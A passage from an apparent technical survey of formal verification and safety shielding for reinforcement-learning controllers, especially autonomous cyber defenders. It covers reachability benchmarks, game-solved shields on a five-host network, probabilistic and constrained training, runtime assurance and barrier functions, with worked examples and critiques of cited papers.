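When a proof fails, a tool can retry with a smaller starting set, but the guarantee then covers only that set. A plant owner therefore needs to know the starting set as well as the result. CORA's 14 proofs include the pole on a cart, but with each starting range cut to 40% of its size, which across four variables leaves less than 3% of the original set. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only with six starting ranges cut to a hundredth of their size, which leaves one part in a trillion. CORA and CROWN-Reach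 proved the quadrotor safe for the full set, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes respectively.

The way a network is trained can affect verification time more than the choice of verification tool. In a navigation benchmark, two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

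Two other benchmarks show how much a result depends on the environment model. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification, assuming it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The immrax tool can only model a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the network advises a pilot, who can respond with different accelerations. For one starting climb rate, the planes stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but come too close if the pilot always picks the worst one. A proof about a security agent that advises a human operator also has to assume something about how the operator responds.

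The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the set of solved cases hardly changed. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its slowest proof from 40 minutes to 14. All of these proofs cover a limited period. A guarantee without a time limit needs other methods, such as a barrier function, which shows that a system can never leave a safe region.

### A verifiable investigation?

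None of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks is a cyber-defence system. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes C-MADF, a cyber-defence system meant to be verifiable. It avoids state explosion by modelling the stages of an investigation instead of the network's hosts.

The system first learns a graph of causes and effects from past security logs. It combines this graph with a predefined list of stages, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution, to produce a roadmap of permitted moves between stages. The policy has 18 actions, and any action the roadmap does not permit gets a probability of zero. The policy should therefore be unable to go straight from an alert to containment. Two networks evaluate each decision, one trained to stop threats and the other to oppose disruptive actions that lack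 enough evidence. If their assessments differ too much, a person makes the decision.

This is a sensible design for model checking. The roadmap has few stages and no loops, so a program could examine every route through it. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the formula

$$\Box\,(u \Rightarrow \Diamond e)$$

where $u$ means that the two networks disagree strongly and $e$ means that the case has gone to a person. But they report no such check. They call their analysis "verification-aligned rather than full formal verification", and say that any guarantee would cover the learned model and not the real environment.

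The formula is also weaker than an operator would want, because it does not say what may happen before the person gets involved. In the published procedure, the system carries out its chosen action, subject to unspecified safeguards, and only then tests whether to escalate. A system that isolated a plant controller and called the operator afterwards would satisfy the formula. A better version would be

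$$\Box\,(u \Rightarrow (\neg d \;\,\mathcal{U}\; e))$$

where $d$ means that the system takes a disruptive action. This forbids disruptive actions from the moment of disagreement until a person has the case.

The roadmap treats only moves that the system has learned with high confidence as hard constraints. Less certain moves remain available, with extra monitoring and possible escalation. A model checker would have to include these less certain moves, and might then find a route to containment that skips the evidence.

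Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on errors caused by the roadmap. If the probability of making a wrongly permitted move is at most $\rho$ at each step, the expected number of such moves in $T$ steps is at most $\rho T$. With $\rho$ = 1% and 20 steps, this allows an average of 0.2 wrong moves per investigation. The theorem only adds up an assumed risk for each step, and the experiments do not measure $\rho$, so the result does not give operators an actual error rate to rely on.

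The experiments test detection and do not show whether the sequence of stages prevents harmful responses, which the roadmap is meant to guarantee. On CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from connected devices, C-MADF raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless records, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. It caught 96.1% of attacks, and 99.7% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 86% of the test records were attacks. If only one record in 1,000 were an attack, about 95% of the system's alarms would be false at the same error rates.

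Because the roadmap is learned from logs, an attacker who can plant false records may be able to change which moves the system permits, and a proof about the altered roadmap would still be valid. Zhang and colleagues include limited poisoning in their threat model, but say that sustained poisoning needs more study. For a rule as simple as "gather evidence before containment", a security team could draw the roadmap by hand. Planted log records could not change it, but it would not adapt to new kinds of attack.

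## How does a shield restrict a policy to safe actions?

A shield checks each action a policy proposes at runtime and allows only those that cannot lead to a safety violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield for reinforcement learning from a safety property and an abstraction of the environment. The computation uses nothing from the policy, so the shield applies to whichever policy is running. A proof about a trained policy covers only that policy, so an operator has to repeat it after every retraining.

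A shield forbids actions based on the system's current state rather than a fixed list, because an action can be harmless now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. After opening or closing, the valve must stay in that position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

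### Solving the game

The algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the defender and an attacker, who may make any move that the model allows. It works backwards from the violations:

1. Mark every state that breaks the safety property.
2. Add every state where it is the attacker's turn and at least one move leads to a marked state.
3. Add every state where it is the defender's turn and all moves lead to marked states.
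4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.

The marked states form the attractor, the set of states from which the attacker can force a violation. The remaining states form the winning region $W$. In a state $s$ of $W$ where it is the defender's turn, the shield permits the actions

$$\text{Safe}(s) = \{a : \text{next}(s,a) \in W\}$$

No attacker move leads out of $W$, because step 2 would have marked any state with such a move. The defender always has a permitted action, because step 3 would have marked any state without one. The system therefore never leaves $W$. The shield also forbids no more than necessary, since every forbidden action leads to a state from which the attacker can force a violation. Both results hold only while the real system behaves as the abstraction allows.

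### A network of five hosts

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) solves this game for a small model network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. An intruder can spread along six one-way links. One, from the gateway to the workstation, represents a forgotten remote-access (VPN) setting that bypasses the web server.

Each host is clean, compromised without the defender's knowledge, detected (compromised with the defender's knowledge), isolated, or destroyed (offline but repairable). The attacker can spread to a clean host, destroy a host it controls, or do nothing. The defender can monitor a host, isolate it, restore an isolated host, fix a destroyed one, or do nothing. Every action is paired with a host, so the defender has 25 actions and the attacker has 15.

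The defender has two rules to keep:

- The database and the backup server must never both be compromised, detected or destroyed at the same time.
- At least three hosts must stay active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed.

The attacker may choose Destroy at most twice, and the algorithm enforces this limit by deleting moves that would exceed it. If it marked the resulting states as violations instead, the attacker could win by breaking its own limit, and the attractor would include every state.

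A state records the condition of each host, whose turn it is, the state of the automaton that tracks the defender's rules (six possibilities) and the Destroy count (four possibilities):

$$5^5 \times 2 \times 6 \times 4 = 150{,}000$$

The algorithm finishes after four iterations.

| Iteration | States added | States marked in total |
|---|---|---|
| Start (rule already broken) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
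| 1 | 19,238 | 119,238 |
| 2 | 6,392 | 125,630 |
| 3 | 256 | 125,886 |
| 4 | 384 | 126,270 |

This leaves 23,730 winning states. They include the starting state, in which only the gateway is compromised, so a safe defence exists. Hsain and Almuhammadi call this result a defensibility certificate. The winning states make up 15.8% of the 150,000 combinations, but this is not the chance of a successful defence, because many combinations cannot occur. In some, for example, the automaton records no broken rule while the database and the backup server are both compromised. Until a rule is broken, the hosts' conditions determine the automaton's state. If the attacker keeps to its limit, at most $5^5 \times 2 \times 3 = 18{,}750$ combinations can therefore occur before a violation, which is fewer than the number of winning states.

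The researchers give a short sample of play.

| Move | Gateway | Web server | Workstation | Database | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | compromised | clean | clean | clean | clean |
| 1. Attacker spreads to the workstation | compromised | clean | compromised | clean | clean |
| 2. Defender monitors the workstation | compromised | clean | detected | clean | clean |
| 3. Attacker spreads to the database | compromised | clean | detected | compromised | clean |
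| 4. Defender isolates the database | compromised | clean | detected | isolated | clean |
| 5. Attacker destroys the workstation | compromised | clean | destroyed | isolated | clean |

Three hosts are now active, and the attacker still holds the gateway and has one Destroy left. If the defender waits, the attacker destroys the gateway and only two hosts remain. The defender can prevent this only by fixing the workstation or restoring the database, so the shield has to forbid the other 23 actions, including waiting.

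### Certified networks can be mostly compromised

Hsain and Almuhammadi solved the game for this network and four variants, and all five received a certificate. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, while the shield kept both inside the winning region, and measured the average share of clean hosts. The last column shows this share for the final 200 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

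| Configuration | Winning states | Defender actions permitted, on average | Hosts clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 23,730 | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| Almost fully connected (13 links) | 23,310 | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| No limit on Destroy | 20,526 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts must stay active | 33,966 | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| VPN bypass removed | 23,858 | 73.3% | 80.7% |

The almost fully connected network and the one without the bypass differ by only 548 winning states. But the defender kept 22.7% of hosts clean in the first (95% interval across seeds, 21.6% to 23.7%) and 80.7% in the second (79.4% to 82.1%).

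Every variant passes because the defender can follow a simple strategy. On its first turn, it isolates the database and never reconnects it, which permanently satisfies the first rule. After that, it repairs each destroyed host immediately. The attacker can take down only one of the other four hosts per turn, so at least three stay active. If the attacker's first move is to destroy the gateway, it loses its only foothold. The strategy works for any arrangement of links, even if the attacker can use Destroy without limit. It would also explain why all 90 random networks that Hsain and Almuhammadi tested under the same rules were defensible.

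In the almost fully connected network, this strategy lets the attacker hold every machine except the backup server (the gateway, the web server and the workstation) while both rules are still satisfied. The certificate is correct, but the rules are weak. The links mainly affect how fast an intruder spreads, which neither rule restricts. An operator who wants most of the network clean must add that to the specification, and the network might then fail to meet it.

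The share of clean hosts is not guaranteed either, because it is an average over learned play and a better attacker could lower it. It also depends on the test's set-up, in which an attacker driven off the network has a 10% chance of returning each time play reaches a fully clean state. A smaller chance of return would probably raise all the scores.

### Masking and replacement

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. Masking removes the forbidden actions beforehand, so the policy can pick only from those left. Replacement checks the policy's choice afterward and substitutes a permitted action if the choice is forbidden.

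With masking, the learner never tries a forbidden action. In effect, it faces a smaller Markov decision process, so the usual convergence results still apply, provided the learner also receives the shield's internal state. The algorithm must handle a list of actions that changes at every step.

Masking also changes what a learner explores. In the five-host game, only Spread reduces the number of clean hosts, and it makes up five of the attacker's 15 actions. Once the attacker has used both Destroys, the mask leaves ten actions, so random exploration picks Spread half the time instead of a third. The restricted attacker therefore learned to spread sooner. For more than half of the training, the defender did better against the attacker with unlimited Destroys, even though that attacker should be stronger in theory.

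Replacement works even on a finished policy, including a vendor's policy that the operator cannot retrain. If training continues, the rejected action must be assigned a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first is to punish the rejected action, which teaches the policy to avoid it but does not guarantee that it will. The second is to give it the reward of the action that replaced it, so the policy never has to learn to distinguish the two actions. In both cases, the shield must stay on after training.

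The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first permitted one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the version with three ranked proposals and no punishment found the best route. In a driving task, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. The shields for both tasks took about two seconds or less to compute. Across four small domains, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones.

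*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that replacement performed better than both masking and projection in its benchmarks. Projection substitutes the closest permitted action, which makes sense for a valve setting, but actions such as "monitor" and "isolate" have no natural distance between them.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a shield that replaces unsafe actions only at the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their shield intervenes earlier, when the policy could become unsafe within a set number of steps. It simulates how the policy and the shield would act together and uses the results to choose among the safe actions. In grid worlds, looking even a short way ahead could be enough to find the best path.

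When a shield replaces a network defender's action, it has to choose the replacement from the actions permitted in the current state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, mention a fixed safe action, such as doing nothing, as the simplest option, but doing nothing loses after move 5 in the five-host game.

### Shields with a risk threshold

The game treats every possible event as if it will happen. If restoring a host fails once in a thousand attempts, the algorithm has to assume that it fails every time, and the winning region may turn out to be empty. Probabilistic shields, which go back at least to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), accept a small risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as

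$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; P_{\min}(s')$$

where $P_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from $s'$. The shield permits $a$ if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, it permits only the least risky ones. For an attacker who chooses moves deliberately, the same calculation uses the attacker's worst choices in place of fixed probabilities.

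The threshold limits the risk of each decision but does not limit how much risk builds up over many decisions. Suppose that each hour a defender can either restore a server, which carries no risk, or monitor it, which carries a 1% risk of losing it. With $\delta$ = 5%, the shield permits monitoring, because the formula assumes the safest possible behaviour from the next step onwards. The shield repeats this calculation every hour and never intervenes, so a policy that always monitors has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of losing the server within 100 hours. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts this limitation to keep the computation manageable. Its shield considers only the current state and ignores the risk already taken.

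A shield that keeps a record of past risk can do better, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can both guarantee a risk limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose an intrusion hits server A or server B with equal probability, and on either one the policy can respond cautiously or take a gamble that always loses the server. The operator accepts a 50% chance of loss. A policy that gambles on only one of the servers meets this limit, but a policy that gambles on both loses every time. When the intrusion hits A, the shield cannot check what the policy would have done on B. If it permits the gamble on both servers, it allows the policy that always loses, and if it blocks the gamble on either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

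This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, so the original shields can be both safe and minimally restrictive. For other limits, Heck and colleagues accept a more restrictive shield. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then builds a list of further permitted choices, each tied to the history that led to it. It adds a choice only if the worst policy allowed by the longer list would still meet the limit.

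One comparison of the approaches used a power-management task with a 5% limit on the probability of reaching a forbidden state. Without a shield, a reward-seeking agent reached that state with probability 47.9%. A common type of probabilistic shield permitted everything the agent did, so the probability stayed the same. A zero-risk shield reduced it to zero and permitted 77.1% of the agent's choices. The new shield held it at 5.0% and permitted 84.8%.

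The new shield can also build its list during operation, without data collected in advance. In that case, it blocks each new choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode. Heck and colleagues show that changing the list in the middle of an episode can allow unsafe policies, so the list must stay fixed until the episode ends. The order of additions also matters, because a useless risky choice added early can use up the allowance for a useful one. On models of up to 87,000 states, the shield handled at least 700 checks per second, so speed is not a problem at this scale.

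### When the defender cannot see the whole state

All of these shields need the true state as input, which a network defender usually doesn't have. In the five-host game, the table of permitted actions depends on which hosts are compromised, and the defender doesn't know this. A live defender therefore couldn't look up which actions are permitted. Hsain and Almuhammadi use the shield to compare network designs before deployment, where full knowledge is a reasonable assumption.

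A shield can keep track of every state that fits the observations so far and permit an action only if it is safe in all of them. Under the rule "never restore a clean host", this shield would forbid Restore until the defender had confirmed an infection. In CAGE 2, monitoring can miss an infection, so the defender would sometimes have to use a step to analyse the host before restoring it.

Reasoning about sets of possible states, instead of single states, makes the problem much larger. If four hosts can each be clean or compromised, there are 16 states but $2^{16} - 1 = 65{,}535$ nonempty sets of states to consider. Some safe strategies need little information, though. The strategy of isolating the database and repairing destroyed hosts depends only on which hosts are offline, which a defender can normally see.

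A probabilistic version can permit more. Suppose one host in ten is infected, and monitoring misses 5% of infections and never raises a false alarm. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance that the host is infected is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9} \approx 0.55\%$$

A shield with a 1% threshold could treat this host as clean, but one that requires certainty could not. However, the 5% figure has to hold for the particular attacker, and a careful intruder will try to evade monitoring.

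### How the game grows with the network

If the rules stay the same, a network of $n$ hosts has $48 \times 5^n$ states, so each extra host makes the game five times as large. Hsain and Almuhammadi built the five-host game in about five seconds on a laptop. The times below are estimates for larger networks, based on that speed and adjusted for the extra actions.

| Hosts | States | Time to build the game |
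|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150,000 | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 470 million | 9 hours |
| 13 (the size of CAGE 2) | 59 billion | 2 months |
| 20 | $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 19,000 years |
| 50 | $4.3 \times 10^{36}$ | – |

Faster software does not help much. A program a thousand times as fast could handle only about four more hosts in the same time. Merging the states in which a rule is already broken and removing impossible combinations shrinks the game by a factor of about 10 to 20, which makes room for fewer than two more hosts.

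Abstraction helps far more. A shield needs only the parts of the model that matter for safety, and according to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is what allows shielding to scale. The two rules of the five-host network mention only the database, the backup server and the number of active hosts, so a model can count the other hosts by condition, as in the CAGE 2 example. For 50 hosts this gives

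$$\binom{52}{4} \times 5^2 \times 48 \approx 325 \text{ million states}$$

which is fewer than the full game has for ten hosts.

The counts do not record which hosts are linked, so the model has to assume that an intruder can spread from any host to any other. This assumption is safe because Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that taking moves away from the attacker never shrinks the winning region, which means that giving it extra moves never enlarges the region. The resulting shield may forbid some actions that are harmless on the real network, but it will not permit dangerous ones. The loss may be small, since adding seven links to the reference network shrank the winning region by only 420 states.

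Another approach is to split the network into segments, each with its own game. Ten segments of five hosts have 1.5 million states in total, compared with $4.3 \times 10^{36}$ for a single game covering all fifty hosts. Each shield's safety guarantee then depends on an assumption about neighbouring segments, for example that they never let in more than one intruder at a time, and someone has to prove that the neighbours' shields satisfy this assumption. Rules that span several segments, such as a minimum number of active hosts overall, have to be divided into local quotas.

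Instead of using the table, a shield can search a few moves ahead each time the policy proposes an action. In the five-host game, the attacker can force a violation within four moves from every losing state that does not already break a rule. Searching at most 15 × 25 × 15 × 25 = 140,625 sequences per proposed action would therefore show whether it leads to a losing state. With 13 hosts the figure is about 6.4 million, which is still feasible. But the four-move limit is known only because Hsain and Almuhammadi solved the whole game. On a larger network, a search of the same depth could miss a violation that takes the attacker six moves to force.

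## What do training constraints and fallback controllers guarantee?

Computing a shield means solving a game against the attacker, which is impractical for large networks without a good abstraction. A designer can use less computation by either putting the limit into the training problem, so that the policy learns to stay within it, or pairing an unverified policy with a simple controller that takes over near the limit.

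### A ceiling on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward. For a network defender, the cost could be 1 each time it shuts down a healthy machine and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward per episode, $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the ceiling. The designer no longer has to guess how many points a wrongful shutdown should lose, as in CAGE 2. The operator states how many shutdowns are acceptable instead.

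The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which combines both quantities into one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$ and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d))$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a learned price for breaking the constraint. The price rises while the cost is above the ceiling and can fall once the cost is below it.

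Suppose each episode contains one ambiguous alert. Isolating the host earns 1 point on average but is a wrongful shutdown 5% of the time, while waiting earns nothing and never causes a wrongful shutdown. With $d$ = 0.01, the best policy isolates the host in 20% of episodes. But for a fixed $\lambda$, the best response is to always isolate if $\lambda$ is below 20 and never isolate if it is above. With $\eta$ = 100 and $\lambda$ = 19.5, the policy always isolates, so its wrongful-shutdown rate is 0.05 and $\lambda$ rises to 23.5. The policy then never isolates, and $\lambda$ falls by 1 at each update until it is back at 19.5.

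The average cost over this cycle of five updates is exactly 0.01, but none of the five policies is the right one. One has a cost five times the ceiling, and the other four never act. The operator gets whichever policy is current when training stops.

Real training changes the policy more gradually, but it oscillates too. One remedy treats the multiplier as the output of a control system and adds terms for the current constraint violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this idea with a controller that also estimates disturbances, and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network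 can wrongly penalise safe states close to dangerous ones.

The theorem behind the Lagrangian method does not cover neural defenders. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) cites a 1999 result that optimizing the policy and the penalty weight gives the same answer in either order, provided the problem can be written as a linear program. A neural policy that observes only part of the computer network does not meet that condition, so the paper reports how often its defenders broke the limits and claims no formal guarantee.

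### What the ceiling allows

A ceiling of 0.01 wrongful shutdowns per episode allows 100 of them in 10,000 episodes. The constraint also treats shutting down one office laptop in each of 100 episodes the same as shutting down 100 machines at once in a single episode.

Many versions also discount later costs, just as they discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a shutdown at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a shutdown, so the actual number of shutdowns can exceed the ceiling. The average also covers the training episodes, not the situations an attacker would pick.

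Meeting the constraint with $d$ set to 0 would amount to a ban, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it never occurs. But during training $J_c - d$ could never be negative, so the penalty weight could rise but never fall, which pushes the policy towards doing nothing. Even tests with no violations would not prove that the cost is zero.

### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 0.1%. If $C$ is the cost of an episode and $q$ is the fraction that counts as the worst, then

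$$\text{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_t \left\{ t + \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C - t,\, 0)] \right\}$$

The best $t$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. Because the formula contains only an expectation, a training algorithm can estimate its value from sampled episodes and impose an upper limit on it. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* cites two training methods that use such a constraint.

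Suppose one defender wrongly shuts down a single machine in 1% of episodes, and another wrongly shuts down 100 machines in one episode out of 10,000. Both average 0.01 wrongful shutdowns per episode. Over the worst 0.1% of episodes, the averages are 1 and 10, so a ceiling of 2 would permit the first defender and rule out the second. Over the worst 1%, both average 1, so the same ceiling would permit both. Because averaging over a tail much wider than the disaster's probability dilutes the disaster, the operator has to choose $q$ with that probability in mind.

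A small $q$ makes the tail hard to measure, because 10,000 episodes contain only ten from the worst 0.1%. The improvement is also limited, since a ceiling of 0.01 on the average over all episodes allows a 100-machine shutdown once in 10,000 episodes, and a ceiling of 2 on the average over the worst 0.1% still allows one in 50,000.

### Constraints taken from a verified model

A designer can prove a limit on the cost before training instead of measuring the cost during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) does this for two simulated robots that patrol a nuclear plant. The robots must visit each of six rooms three times without running down their batteries. One room is radioactive, and each pass through it carries an assumed 3% to 7% risk of damage, depending on the route.

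The method is called Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, divides it into four stages:

1. An analyst lists the objectives, costs and hazards.
2. The analyst builds an abstract Markov decision process that contains only what affects them. It records rooms and visits, for example, but not the robots' exact positions.
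3. A model checker (PRISM in these studies) searches the abstract model for plans that meet the limits, and a person chooses one.
4. The robots learn in a detailed simulator, from which the designer has removed every action that conflicts with the chosen plan.

In one of Riley's tests, the probability of damage had to stay below 10%. Ordinary learners repeatedly broke this limit over 300 episodes, even late in training, although they were penalized for damage. The constrained learners stayed at about 7% throughout. They conserved less battery power than the ordinary learners at first, but more by the end. On another map, three learning algorithms all stayed within a 20% limit.

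Riley calculated the 7% by adding up the assumed risk of each entry into a radioactive area. The abstract model uses the same assumptions, so the figure is not an independent measurement of damage. It confirms that the constraints worked, but not that the robots would survive real radiation this often. Riley and colleagues say that the guarantees concern the abstract model and may fail if that model leaves out something important.

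This method is more restrictive than a shield because it limits the robots to one plan instead of allowing every action that keeps safety possible. But it limits the risk over a whole mission, whereas a shield that applies a threshold to each decision lets small risks add up.

The abstract model also grows quickly. With two robots and eight places to visit up to three times each, there are up to $8^2 \times 4^8$, or about 4.2 million, combinations, and each extra robot multiplies this by eight. Riley tested at most three robots, all on navigation tasks, and found that the available tools had trouble with more than two objectives at once. A security team could treat network segments as rooms and the chance that a Restore interrupts production as the risk, but it would need a good estimate of that chance.

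### Steering a finished policy

Operators may want to change a defender's priorities during an incident, when there is no time to retrain it. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained policy while it runs. Its modified version of CAGE 2 has 16 hosts, including three critical servers (authentication, database and front-end) that the reward leaves out. Training on that reward gives a policy no incentive to protect them.

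Mujtaba and colleagues therefore add a protective policy, which favours actions that serve a goal chosen by the operator: confidentiality, integrity or availability. The defender draws its action from a mixture of the two:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}$$

In the adaptive version, $\alpha$ is 1 while the defender sees that an attack has hit a critical server relevant to the goal, and 0 otherwise.

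The table gives results with availability as the goal, against an attacker that targets the critical servers. Damage is a weighted index of harm to those servers. The score is the CAGE 2 reward for the rest of the network, and the best possible score is zero. Scores for the two network sizes are not comparable, because episodes lasted 400 steps on the larger network and 200 on the smaller one.

| Defender | Damage, 16 hosts | Score, 16 hosts | Damage, 46 hosts | Score, 46 hosts |
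|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.56 | −8,343 |
| Trained policy alone | 0.61 | −588 | 0.59 | −2,102 |
| Equal mixture ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | 0.15 | −1,947 | 0.14 | −11,627 |
| Protective policy alone ($\alpha$ = 1) | 0.09 | −5,492 | 0.08 | −29,726 |
| Retrained with a bonus for protective actions | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.48 | −2,974 |
| Adaptive | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 |

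On the small network, retraining outperformed the adaptive method on both measures. On the larger network, retraining hardly protected the critical servers, possibly because the bonus became too rare for the policy to learn from. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that adaptive shaping offers a balanced and practical trade-off.

That conclusion is too favorable for availability on the larger network, where the adaptive defender scored worse than a defender that only monitors. Restores can account for at most 400 of the 11,206 points it lost, so nearly all of the loss came from the attacker's actions elsewhere. With confidentiality as the goal, the adaptive defender scored much better on the same network, at −3,264.

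The method has no formal guarantee. Its rule changes $\alpha$ only after an attack has hit a critical server, and the defender detects the hit one step later. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest reacting to earlier signs of compromise.

### Switching before it is too late

Runtime assurance also switches between two controllers, but it switches before damage occurs, and the second controller is verified. In its classic form, the Simplex design, a learned controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches control between it and a simple backup controller.

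The switching condition depends on the recoverable set $R$, which contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At each check, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if

$$\text{Reach}_\Delta(x) \subseteq R$$

where $\text{Reach}_\Delta(x)$ contains every state the system could be in by the next check, whatever the learned controller does. If the condition holds, the system will still be in $R$ at the next check. If it fails, the backup controller takes over while the system is still in $R$. The argument requires no knowledge of the learned controller, which could be a neural network of any size.

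In the water tank described earlier, the level can rise by 5 mm per second. Suppose the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, and the backup controller takes 60 seconds to close the inlet valve, steadily slowing the rise to zero. The water can rise 5 cm between checks and another 15 cm while the valve closes, so the monitor must switch to the backup controller at the first check that finds the level less than 20 cm below the rim. Switching at 10 cm would be too late for even a perfect backup controller to prevent an overflow.

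Networks have no obvious equivalent of closing a valve. In the five-host game, one possible backup is to isolate the database and then repair each destroyed host immediately. This backup can fail if the attacker holds the gateway and the workstation, the database is still connected, and the learned policy uses its turn to monitor. The attacker destroys the workstation, the backup isolates the database, and the attacker destroys the gateway. Only two hosts remain active, which breaks the rule. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to switch to the backup a turn earlier, near the start of the game. A backup that can recover from more situations gives the learned policy more freedom but is harder to verify.

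The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot tamper with the monitor, its sensors or the backup controller. If all of them run on the network under attack, this is a strong assumption.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

For physical systems, a barrier function can define the safe region and limit how fast the system approaches its edge. It is a function $h$ of the state that is at least 0 inside the safe set and negative outside it. If the state $x$ changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the control action, the policy $\pi$ must satisfy

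$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

for every state in the safe set. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is now a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all. A system that starts inside therefore never leaves, and this guarantee has no time limit, unlike the reachability proofs for a fixed number of steps.

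A filter can enforce the condition on a policy that does not satisfy it. At each moment it solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

so it makes the smallest change to the learned action that satisfies the condition. For the tank, let $h$ be the distance from the water to the rim and $\alpha$ be 0.01 per second. With the water 1 m below the rim, the limit is 10 mm per second, and the filter changes nothing because the water cannot rise that fast. At 20 cm the limit is 2 mm per second, so if the policy asks for 5, the filter allows 2.

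This works only if the valve responds instantly. With the slow valve, the water keeps rising after the command, and the filter may find that no command satisfies the condition. A valid barrier function has to subtract the stopping distance, as a driver would:

$$h = s - 6v^2$$

where $s$ is the distance to the rim in millimetres and $v$ is the rate of rise in millimetres per second. At 5 mm per second, the second term is the 15 cm calculated above. Closing the valve at full speed then keeps $h$ exactly constant, so the filter always has a safe command available.

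A Lyapunov function establishes a different property: that the system returns to its target. It is a function $V$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step:

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

for some $\kappa$ above 0. For the controller that halves the water's deviation $d$ every minute, $V = d^2$ shrinks to a quarter each time, so $\kappa$ = 0.75. If an engineer finds such a function for a backup controller, the states with $V$ below a suitable value can serve as the recoverable set.

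Barrier functions suit physical plants better than networks because a quantity such as a water level has a rate of change, while a host is either compromised or not. In a discrete system, the shield's winning region is the counterpart of a barrier function's safe set.

### Verifying a learned barrier function

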